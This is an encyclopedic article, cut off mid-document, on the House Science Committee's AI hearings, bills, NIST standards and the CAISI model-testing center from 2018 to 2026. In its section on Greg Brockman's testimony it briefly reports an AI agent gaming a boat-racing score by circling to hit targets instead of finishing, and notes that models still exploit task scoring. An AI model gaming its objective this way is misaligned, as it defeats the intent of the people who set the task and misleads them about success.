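# Hearings on artificial intelligence in the US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee

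## The committee, its powers and its record on AI

The Committee on Science, Space, and Technology is the standing committee of the US House of Representatives that oversees most federal civilian research. It writes legislation for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and education, and for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. Between June 2018 and December 2026, it held more than a dozen hearings on artificial intelligence, with witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, universities, federal laboratories and the White House. The resulting bills mostly concern research programs and voluntary guidance, largely because of how the House divides subjects among its committees.

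### What the committee oversees

Rule X of the House of Representatives assigns every bill to a committee by subject. Its list for the Science Committee has fourteen items, including NIST, NSF, NASA, the National Weather Service, all energy research, the government's nonmilitary energy laboratories, and scientific research and development in general. The list does not name AI or the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Michael Kratsios directed in 2026. Both fall under the committee's Research and Technology Subcommittee. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *Jurisdiction and Rules*, that subcommittee covers OSTP, NIST, NSF and "emerging technology policy", which includes AI, biotechnology and quantum technology.

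Other committees have jurisdiction over most questions of what companies may sell and on what terms. Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection, communications and interstate commerce. Judiciary handles copyright, patents, antitrust, civil liberties and criminal law, and Armed Services handles military research. Jurisdiction over standards and commerce has been split since July 1958, when the House created the Science Committee, then called Science and Astronautics. The House gave it oversight of the Bureau of Standards, now NIST, which had belonged to the commerce committee, but left the regulation of commerce with that committee.

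A House committee generally cannot report a bill (send it to the full House) on a subject the House has not referred to it. Members of the Science Committee who want to act on AI therefore work through the agencies the committee oversees. NSF can fund research, the Energy Department's laboratories can run supercomputers, and NIST can write test methods that companies are free to adopt. None of the three licenses AI models or fines the companies that build them. A bill to set up a testing center inside NIST falls well within the committee's jurisdiction, but if the bill made the center's tests a condition of sale, Energy and Commerce would have a strong claim to it.

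The committee's jurisdiction can overlap with that of other committees, since the Speaker may refer one bill to several. The Research and Technology Subcommittee's remit also includes regulatory policy as it affects technological development. Hearings range more widely than bills because members can ask a witness about almost anything. Party preference also influences the committee's approach, but the committee would probably lean toward research and voluntary standards under either majority, because those are the tools it has.

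### From a hearing to a law

The chair picks a hearing's subject and, under the House Science Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, normally announces it at least a week ahead. The majority's staff then write a charter, a short memo telling members what the hearing is for and who will testify. The charter for the June 2018 hearing, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), fits on one page. The hearing's first stated purpose was to understand the state of the technology and the difference between narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, and general AI, which would handle most tasks.

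The majority usually picks most of the witnesses and the minority names one. If most minority members ask before the hearing ends, the rules also entitle the minority to at least one day of testimony from its own witnesses. Witnesses must file written statements 48 hours in advance where practicable. Those from outside government must also disclose any related federal grants, contracts or foreign government funding from the previous 36 months, and any fiduciary position in an organization with an interest in the subject. These disclosures are useful in AI hearings because many witnesses work for companies that the policy under discussion would affect.

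At a hearing, each witness has five minutes to summarize their testimony. Members then ask questions for five minutes each, alternating between the parties. Only two members need to be present to take testimony. Because speaking time is short, witnesses tend to put their detailed proposals in their written statements. Members have ten days after the hearing to send further questions, and the answers join the record. The committee prints some transcripts, nearly verbatim, after speakers have had a chance to check them. Until then, readers can use the documents each party posts. For the hearing of December 1, 2026, House Science Committee Republicans' *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) links to the charter, four written testimonies, two Republican opening statements and a video. The Democrats post their documents on a separate website.

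To change the law, the committee needs a bill and a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full House. The chair must publish the text at least 48 hours before the markup, and members should submit amendments at least 24 hours before. Any three members can force a recorded vote. One-third of the committee must be present to vote on amendments, and a majority must be present to send the bill to the full House.

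A reported bill then needs time on the House floor. The Rules Committee can propose terms of debate, which the House adopts by majority vote. The House can also suspend its rules and pass the bill with two-thirds in favor, which suits bills with support in both parties. The Senate must pass the same text, and the two chambers settle any differences through a conference committee or by trading amendments. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

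The Science Committee writes authorizations, which create programs and set how much may be spent on them, but a different committee handles the appropriations that provide the money. A law authorizing AI research at NSF permits spending and sets a target for it, and the appropriators can then fund the research in full, in part or not at all. Since 2025 Democrats have also complained of a gap between what Congress appropriates and what agencies spend. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's ranking member (its senior minority member), accused agencies of withholding money that Congress had told them to spend. She proposed statutory language "more prescriptive on how money is spent".

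Few science bills get through all of these steps on their own, so their sponsors often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law that way in January 2021. But the Armed Services Committee leads on the defense bill, so the Science Committee has to bargain for a place in it and compete with others trying to add their own legislation.

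A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. In December 2024 Axios reported that the CREATE AI Act, which would have given a shared pool of computing and data for researchers a permanent basis in law, had not been attached to must-pass legislation and would need to be reintroduced the next year. Its sponsors had to start again with a new bill number and new votes. Any bill the committee approved in 2025 or 2026 will also lapse if it is not law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

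### Briefings and letters

Much of the committee's AI work happens outside hearings. In a briefing, officials or company staff inform members, usually in private and without a published transcript, so the public may learn little more than that it took place. The chair, Brian Babin of Texas, issued a statement on September 15, 2026, after a briefing on a cyber incident involving an AI agent, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the House Science Committee Republicans' index of the majority's statements.

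Letters take even less effort, and any member can send one. In October 2026, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *News*, the senior Democrats on the House committees that share responsibility for AI policy wrote to five developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. They asked the companies to report safety incidents, and cases of models acting against their developers' intentions, to Congress within 48 hours. The companies were free to decline, since a letter from the minority is only a request. Only the chair can issue the committee's subpoenas, after notifying the ranking member, and any investigation in the committee's name needs the chair's approval.

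### The main AI hearings

The table lists the committee's main hearings on AI, with the chair of the full committee or of the subcommittee that held each one.

| Date | Title | Chair | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2018 | Artificial Intelligence – With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility | Barbara Comstock (Research and Technology) and Randy Weber (Energy) | Listed in the charter: Jaime Carbonell (Carnegie Mellon), Tim Persons (Government Accountability Office), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Fei-Fei Li (AI4ALL) |
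| June 26, 2019 | Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications | Eddie Bernice Johnson (full committee) | Meredith Whittaker (AI Now Institute), Jack Clark (OpenAI), Joy Buolamwini (Algorithmic Justice League), Georgia Tourassi (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) |
| September 26, 2019 | Online Imposters and Disinformation | Mikie Sherrill (Investigations and Oversight) | Siwei Lyu (University at Albany), Hany Farid (UC Berkeley), Camille François (Graphika) |
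| September 29, 2022 | Trustworthy AI: Managing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence | Haley Stevens (Research and Technology) | Elham Tabassi (NIST), Charles Isbell (Georgia Tech), Jordan Crenshaw (US Chamber of Commerce), Navrina Singh (Credo AI) |
| June 22, 2023 | Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest | Frank Lucas (full committee) | Jason Matheny (RAND), Shahin Farshchi (Lux Capital), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard), Dewey Murdick (Georgetown) |
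| October 18, 2023 | Balancing Knowledge and Governance: Foundations for Effective Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence | Mike Collins (Research and Technology) and Jay Obernolte (Investigations and Oversight) | Elham Tabassi (NIST), Michael Kratsios (Scale AI), Emily Bender (University of Washington) |
| February 6, 2024 | Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries | Frank Lucas (full committee) | Tess deBlanc-Knowles (NSF), Georgia Tourassi (Oak Ridge), Chaouki Abdallah (Georgia Tech), Louay Chamra (Oakland University), Jack Clark (Anthropic) |
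| April 8, 2025 | DeepSeek: A Deep Dive | Jay Obernolte (Research and Technology) | Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Gregory Allen (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Julia Stoyanovich (New York University), Tim Fist (Institute for Progress) |
| December 10, 2025 | The Genesis Mission: Prioritizing American Science and Technology Leadership | Committee chair: Brian Babin | — |
| January 14, 2026 | Advancing America's AI Action Plan | Jay Obernolte (Research and Technology) | Michael Kratsios (OSTP) |
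| February 24, 2026 | Powering America's AI Future: Assessing Policy Options to Increase Data Center Infrastructure | Rich McCormick (Investigations and Oversight) | Paige Lambermont (Competitive Enterprise Institute), Marsden Hanna (Google), Eric Masanet (UC Santa Barbara) |
| July 22, 2026 | Unleashing the Golden Age of Science (on research and technology priorities for fiscal year 2027) | Committee chair: Brian Babin | — |
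| December 1, 2026 | Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery | Jay Obernolte (Research and Technology) | Gevorg Grigoryan (Generate:Biomedicines), Donald Overton Jr. (A11yVets), Olivia Gámez Holzhaus (Rhodium Scientific), Terence Tao (UCLA) |

Several witnesses returned in new jobs. Clark spoke for OpenAI in 2019 and for Anthropic in 2024. Kratsios appeared in 2023 as an executive of Scale AI, a data company, and again in January 2026, when he was the president's science adviser and the only witness (House Science Committee Republicans, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026).

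The hearings' subjects also shifted, from what AI is and whom it might harm toward competition with China and the physical infrastructure AI needs. Hill Heat's *Assessing Policy Options to Increase Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes the February 2026 hearing as examining federal permits for data centers and energy projects. By then, AI also came up in hearings on other subjects. The 2025 entries in House Science Committee Democrats' *Hearings* include one on AI in farm chemicals and another on nuclear power for AI infrastructure, so any count of AI hearings depends on what qualifies as one.

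### The chairs and the 2026 election

The Congressional Research Service's *House Standing Committee Chairs and Ranking Members* (2026) lists four chairs of the committee in these years. Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, served from 2013 through 2018. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, served from 2019 through 2022 and, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted, was the first woman and the first African American to lead the committee. Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, served in 2023 and 2024, and Babin took over in 2025.

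Babin's party lost the House on November 3, 2026, and Democrats also won the Senate. The next morning, Lofgren said in a statement that she would seek the chair (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). Her first stated aim was to stop what she called Trump's "politicization of science", and on AI she called for "responsible regulations" that would also foster innovation. A week after the election, FedScoop described her as poised to lead the committee. She told the outlet that her three legislative priorities would be AI, quantum technology and fusion, though politics might make AI the hardest of the three.

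Republicans control the committee until the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Obernolte could still chair the hearing of December 1. Lofgren had already begun preparing for the change. On November 12, she told agencies, companies and individuals involved in the Democrats' inquiries in writing to preserve their records (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026). If she becomes chair, she will be able to subpoena them.

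## Public research and voluntary standards

Supporters of public research on AI have made much the same argument since 2018. They say the government should share computing and data with researchers because advanced AI needs computing that mainly large companies own, and because universities do work that companies will not. The dispute over standards is about whether voluntary guidance is strong enough.

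### The case for sharing computing and data

According to the House Science Committee's transcript of the June 26, 2018 hearing, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said OpenAI had used around 10,000 machines to train a system that played Dota 2, a complex strategy video game. He did not see how a university lab could get resources on that scale. Universities also had trouble keeping researchers, because industrial labs paid so much more.

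In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gave nearly the same reason for his CREATE AI Act, which would make the shared pool, called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), permanent. He said that as computing needs grow, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The evidence for this premise is strong, but it also suggests that a public program can do little about the gap. In January 2023 a federal task force estimated that NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the largest AI companies each spend many times that on computing every year. A shared pool with that budget could not train models to rival theirs, but it could let academics study, test and modify smaller models, which is a more modest but probably more realistic goal. The government also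 already owns some very large computers. Randy Weber, who co-chaired the 2018 hearing, noted that the Energy Department's Summit machine had just been ranked the world's fastest, though AI researchers share such machines with many other fields.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *House Science Committee Testimony* that AI was "too important to be owned by private interests alone" and that public research could give it a transparent and ethical foundation. She thought universities were well placed to study AI's effects because they already employ social scientists and humanities scholars alongside engineers.

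Companies may do some of this work too. Brockman told the same hearing that industry was doing fundamental research, and Li was also chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. But a company probably has less reason to publish findings that embarrass it.

Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but his written statement is in the record. He worried most about people. Companies were hiring away the professors who would have trained the next generation, and he admitted that he did not know how to change the incentives. His proposals were:

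- more money for NSF and the defense agencies that had supported AI research for decades
- a fee of about $30,000 on each company-sponsored visa in an expanded program, which could pay for some 30,000 scholarships
- a national AI center, with stable long-term funding, for projects that need dozens of researchers

Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, drew on a forum of experts that his agency had convened in 2017. He suggested that the government encourage data sharing, including of restricted federal data, and support places to test new systems. He also wanted better federal employment statistics, since nobody could say how many jobs AI would create or destroy.

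Sharing data is harder than sharing computers because much of the most useful data is private. Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory described one way to share such data at the June 2019 hearing. Cancer registries voluntarily sent records to a secure facility at Oak Ridge, and only trained researchers from the Energy Department's laboratories could use them. This protects patients but excludes most of the academics whom sharing is meant to help.

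### What Brockman said about general AI

Barbara Comstock, who chaired the 2018 hearing with Weber, opened it by saying that artificial general intelligence was decades away. Persons thought it unlikely to arrive for decades, "if at all". Brockman disagreed, saying that nobody could confidently rule out it arriving sooner. He defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

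Brockman's evidence was the growth of computing. The amount of computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have given a 12-fold increase over the same period. He expected the faster trend to last another five years.

That forecast was too high. Doubling every three and a half months means growing about elevenfold a year, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. His broader view has held up much better than Comstock's. Eight years after the hearing, general-purpose models write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks as agents, though people still argue over whether this meets his definition. His claim was also fairly safe, since "we can't rule it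 out" would have been hard to disprove.

Brockman's warning about badly specified goals has also held up, as developers still struggle with models that exploit how tasks are scored. In written answers after the hearing, he described a system that OpenAI had trained to score points in a boat-racing game. Its boat circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race, hitting the same targets as they reappeared while catching fire and crashing into other boats.

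Brockman mainly asked the government to measure AI progress, so that policymakers could rely on forecasts instead of intuition. When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether this would take a new agency, Brockman said existing ones could do it and welcomed a role for NIST.

### Voluntary standards and their critics

A voluntary standard is an agreed way of making, testing or describing something, which organizations can choose to follow. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a law, usually with penalties for breaking it. A standard can become binding if a regulator, a court or a government buyer requires it.

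The four witnesses at the hearing of June 26, 2019 wanted different amounts of compulsion. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, wanted the most. In the House Science Committee's transcript, she asked Congress to:

- require an assessment of an AI system's likely effects before any company or agency buys or uses it
- make companies waive trade secrecy where it blocks oversight
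- require public disclosure when AI helps make decisions about consumers
- strengthen protections for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors at technology companies

McNerney asked how companies could give up trade secrets without losing ground to China. Whittaker replied that the waiver would cover independent auditors and researchers and would not make everything public.

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a researcher at MIT, presented the hearing's most concrete evidence, a study she had co-written of Amazon's face-analysis software. The software misclassified the gender of 31 percent of women of color but made no errors on white men. Comparing error rates by gender or skin color alone showed smaller gaps, so a test had to combine the two to find the group with the highest error rate. These figures do not show how often the software would match a face to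 the wrong person, the error that matters most in police use.

Buolamwini said an Amazon vice president had made false statements to discredit the work. She wanted research funding free of conflicts of interest and proposed a 0.5 percent tax on the revenue of six large technology companies, which she said would raise more than $4 billion. She also asked that federally funded research on AI involving people document which demographic groups its data included and left out. For hiring software, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019) called for outside testing, oversight by knowledgeable regulators and consequences for companies that violate civil rights law.

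Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, wanted NIST or a similar government agency to test AI systems regularly and tell the public what they did well, what they did badly and whom they failed. He also suggested labels for widely used datasets and more money for research that brings together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. Tourassi, who spoke for one of the Energy Department's laboratories, proposed that those laboratories serve as a neutral place to test sensitive datasets and algorithms, and to keep testing them after release.

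Whittaker argued against relying on voluntary measures because companies had published many ethical principles, none of them backed by public enforcement. A company with a bad product can decline to be tested, or can read the guidance and do nothing. Clark's position amounts to a reply that the government cannot write a sensible rule about bias or safety until someone can measure them. He called his own proposals "necessary but not sufficient," so he and Whittaker partly agreed.

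Buolamwini's research gives each of them some support. She and Deborah Raji retested IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii after an earlier study had published their error rates. All three had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women, though no law required it. Amazon, which the earlier study had not tested, had the 31 percent error rate. Publishing measurements can evidently change what companies do, at least when outsiders can test the product and the results are embarrassing. It has much less effect on systems that outsiders cannot examine, which was Whittaker's point about trade secrets.

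### From testimony to law

The record only partly supports the claim, often made by members, that hearings are the source of legislation. Before any witness spoke at a 2018 hearing, Comstock said she would introduce a bill that day directing NIST to support AI development, and the committee's chair, Lamar Smith, said members would mark it up the next day. Brockman's testimony therefore could not have inspired the bill, though it could have encouraged the bill's supporters.

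The 2019 hearing is more likely to have influenced legislation. Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, said the committee would work on bipartisan legislation for a national AI strategy over the next few months, and Frank Lucas, then the ranking member, wrote that he looked forward to the witnesses' input. In March 2020 Lucas and the chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law as part of the defense bill in January 2021.

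The act set up a national program to coordinate federal AI research. It authorized about $4.8 billion over five years for NSF's AI work and about $391 million for NIST's. Congress gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and told it to develop best practices for documenting training data, including which populations a dataset includes and excludes. Buolamwini had requested almost exactly this for federally funded research, but other researchers were proposing the same thing, so the similarity does not prove that the drafters took the idea from her. The evidence linking Clark's testimony to NIST's instructions is weaker, consisting of timing and a general resemblance.

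From the law to the framework, the link is fully documented. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on the schedule that Congress had set. The framework divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who in the organization is responsible for AI risks.
- **Map:** work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test for those harms and track them.
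- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce first, and act.

The framework does not set a passing score or an acceptable level of risk. Hospitals, banks and software companies can therefore all use it, but two companies can both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

The hearing of September 29, 2022 took place while NIST was finishing the framework and had already published a second draft. Elham Tabassi, who led the work at NIST, testified alongside witnesses from Georgia Tech, the US Chamber of Commerce and Credo AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risks. The last two had an interest in the outcome because the Chamber's members would have to comply with any rules, and Credo AI's customers were organizations trying to show that they managed AI responsibly.

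President Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022, seven weeks before Tabassi testified, so the hearing came too late to shape it. The act authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years, created an NSF directorate for turning research into technology, and listed AI among that directorate's priority fields. It also directed NIST to continue its AI work, as the committee's 2018 bill would have done. Congress later appropriated much less than the act authorized. For fiscal year 2024, NSF received about $9.1 billion of the roughly $15.6 billion authorized.

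The hearing of October 18, 2023 came nine months after the framework's release and almost a year after ChatGPT's. Tabassi returned, joined by Michael Kratsios of Scale AI, which sold training data and model testing, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender had co-written a well-known 2021 paper arguing that developers should carefully document the text they use to train language models.

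Twelve days later, Biden signed an executive order that directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to the framework and told NSF to start a NAIRR pilot within 90 days. The hearing probably came too late to affect the order.

The 2020 act created the task force that designed NAIRR, and both Li and Tabassi were members. The task force published its plan in January 2023, and NSF launched the pilot a year later with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. Of the 2018 witnesses, Li has the best-documented influence on later policy, though more through the task force than through her testimony. Brockman's remarks about academic computing anticipated the program, but the only evidence of a connection is that they came first.

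Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the computing the pilot has depended on. This helps a small budget go further, but it fits poorly with Li's case for research independent of private interests.

### The bills of June 2026

On June 25, 2026, the committee approved nine bills on AI research and standards, and H.R. 9363, which concerns the federal center that tests AI models. The table draws on the list in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) and on Roll Call's descriptions.

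| Bill | Sponsors named at the markup | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act | Obernolte | Make NAIRR permanent |
| H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act | Fong, Salinas | Expand AI education and workforce training at NSF |
| H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act | Kean, Amo | Support AI teaching materials and teacher training for grades K–12 |
| H.R. 6461, READ AI Models Act | McBride, Obernolte | Develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models |
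| H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Foushee, Moylan | Support standards for tracing the origin of digital content |
| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Ross, Hurd | Set up a voluntary program at NIST to track flaws in AI systems |
| H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act | Lofgren, Lucas | Train people to build trustworthy AI |
| H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Babin, Lofgren | Write voluntary guidelines for making federal data usable in AI training |
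| H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Subramanyam | Improve measurement of data centers' energy and water use |

The CREATE AI Act passed 29–0. Only two of the other bills drew opposition, each from a single Republican. Mike Kennedy of Utah voted against the K–12 bill, and Daniel Webster of Florida voted against the data center bill. Roll Call reported that neither explained his vote at the markup.

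Several of the bills resemble requests from 2019. The READ AI Models Act provides for labeling models, much as Clark had suggested labeling datasets, and the flaw-tracking bill would give researchers a place to report problems like those Buolamwini found. Lofgren compared it to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's catalog of security weaknesses in software. But none of the nine bills would require companies to assess their systems or admit auditors, which Whittaker had asked for. This may help explain the near-unanimous votes, since the bills impose few burdens on anyone except the agencies that would carry them out.

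After the markup, each bill still had to pass both chambers before the end of this Congress. The CREATE AI Act failed to do so in the last Congress. The NAIRR pilot can operate without the act, but a future administration could end the pilot more easily than a program written into law.

### More money for AI, less for science

The committee's recent hearings on research have dealt with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The mission had no defined budget at its launch. The committee held a hearing on it on December 10, 2025. The mission partly follows the approach Tourassi had described in 2019, in which federal laboratories supply the computing and look after the data.

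At the budget hearing of July 22, 2026, Kratsios, by then director of OSTP, said the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and go to research awards, datasets and facilities, while total federal funding for research was set to fall in 2027.

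The pledge therefore seems to give AI a larger share of a shrinking total rather than add to public research. That may be worthwhile if AI speeds up work in other sciences, as the administration expects. But it is risky because AI tools depend on the fields that would lose money. For example, a model that predicts how a material will behave has to be trained on laboratory measurements, and someone has to check its predictions. Cuts to university grants would also weaken the main reason for NAIRR, since shared computing is of little use to a lab that cannot pay its researchers.

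Members pressed Kratsios on nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and on gaps between planned and actual spending. Kratsios said he did not know the details, Kovac reported. He also defended a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research to fund. Thousands of scientists had objected to the rule. Kratsios argued that too few grants now went to groundbreaking ideas, and said NSF would continue to make awards on merit.

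## The federal center that tests AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office inside NIST, measures what advanced AI models can do and looks for security weaknesses in them. It needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. Unlike a regulator, it cannot require companies to get a license before releasing a model or order them to hold one back. The committee has twice approved bills to establish the center in law, and by December 2026 other members of Congress were proposing to let the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

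### The June 2023 hearing

The committee discussed federal testing at length on June 22, 2023, a few months before the center existed. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rapid transcription with approximate wording, covers five witnesses. Most wanted more testing, but they disagreed about who should have to submit to it.

Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, proposed the largest role for the government. He compared AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals, where government testing had made products safer and helped American companies win customers' trust. He asked for risk assessments before companies trained very large models and safety evaluations before they deployed them. Companies would also have to report their largest training runs, such as those using more than 10^26 computing operations. President Biden's executive order that October used the same threshold.

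Matheny proposed enforcing safety testing through federal cloud computing contracts. The government buys cloud computing from companies that also rent computers to AI developers. It could make those companies require safety testing for every customer training a large model, including customers with no federal contract. This would not need a licensing agency, but it would miss any developer that used its own data centers and sold nothing to the government.

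Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had led work on AI ethics at Twitter, wanted outsiders to do much of the testing. She asked for researchers to have access to models, and for red teaming, in which experts try to find a system's flaws, to receive funding and legal protection. "Brakes help you drive faster," she said. When companies she had advised abandoned AI projects, it was usually because they could not predict what a system would do or tell whether it was legal. She proposed a federal body that would do research and share good practice without regulating anyone, which is close to what CAISI became.

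Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked Chowdhury whether ethical guidelines would be voluntary. Chowdhury said yes, then began to make an exception for high-risk uses. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, interrupted and joked, "We don't do voluntary here at Congress." The committee's bills since then have relied almost entirely on voluntary measures.

Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mainly wanted the government to learn more. He suggested tracking AI incidents and developing a pool of outside auditors. He thought licensing would probably require new powers for existing agencies and perhaps a new agency. He said fear of China should not deter oversight, but he also told Babin that US restrictions on satellite dealings with China had backfired, because Japanese and European companies developed products outside the American rules and took market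 share.

Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital, an investor in Hugging Face, was more worried about competition. He said that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train and that start-ups depended on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing. He did accept safety tests for self-driving cars, once engineers understood how the cars failed.

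Matheny and Delangue disagreed most clearly about open release, which lets anyone download a model. Matheny wanted to require red teaming before a developer published one of the largest models, because nobody could take it back afterward. Delangue replied that secrecy slowed the United States more than China. Their positions are easier to reconcile than they sounded, because Matheny's rule would have applied only to the largest models. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 open models, and Delangue said most companies used small, specialized ones.

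Zoe Lofgren raised registration as a middle course. Licensing would require developers to get permission, whereas under registration the government would know who is building what and could step in to prevent harm. She doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system for models that even their creators did not fully understand. Obernolte disliked the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it made software sound human, and he wanted measurable properties instead, such as robustness and repeatability. He later sponsored both bills to write the center into law.

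### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

NIST announced the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) traces the center to discussions at that month's AI Safety Summit in Britain. Congress had not created the center, and the committee's leaders soon had questions about it.

On December 14, the chairs and ranking members of the full committee and two subcommittees wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the six signers were worried about the transparency of research that the institute might fund outside government. Their complaints about AI safety research included self-referential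 findings, too little rigorous criticism and disagreement over basic definitions, according to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*.

The letter named no intended recipient of the grant. A news report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified RAND as one, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the plans. RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. The signers clearly had RAND in mind, since the letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research without academic peer review, but the evidence for the grant itself is weaker. Six months earlier, Matheny had asked the same committee to invest in research on evaluating AI models.

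The signers of the December letter were not trying to close the institute. In February 2024, two of them, Obernolte and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, led a request for an extra $10 million to set it up, and a third, Lofgren, joined them, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Stevens's office.

That September the committee approved H.R. 9497, which would have established the center in law. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, the center would support American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025. Because the institute still had no statute, the Trump administration could rename it CAISI in June 2025 without asking Congress. The 2026 bill's statement of purpose closely follows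 the earlier one but leaves out the words "robustness, resilience, and safety."

Testing continued under the new name. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The new agreements let government evaluators test models before release, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also oversees an interagency group that assesses these risks. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what controls might follow a bad result.

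### What the June 2026 order changed

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 did not give CAISI the power to block a model. The order told the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Developers could then submit those models up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

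The order bars using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new reviews might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, since much of the government's expertise is there.

A separate White House accord followed on September 29, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they face no penalty for missing the date. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

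Informal pressure may go further than these documents suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, companies may already be reluctant to release a model over the government's objection. A legal duty would still be different, because it would come with published criteria and a right to challenge a refusal in court.

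### H.R. 9363 and its budget

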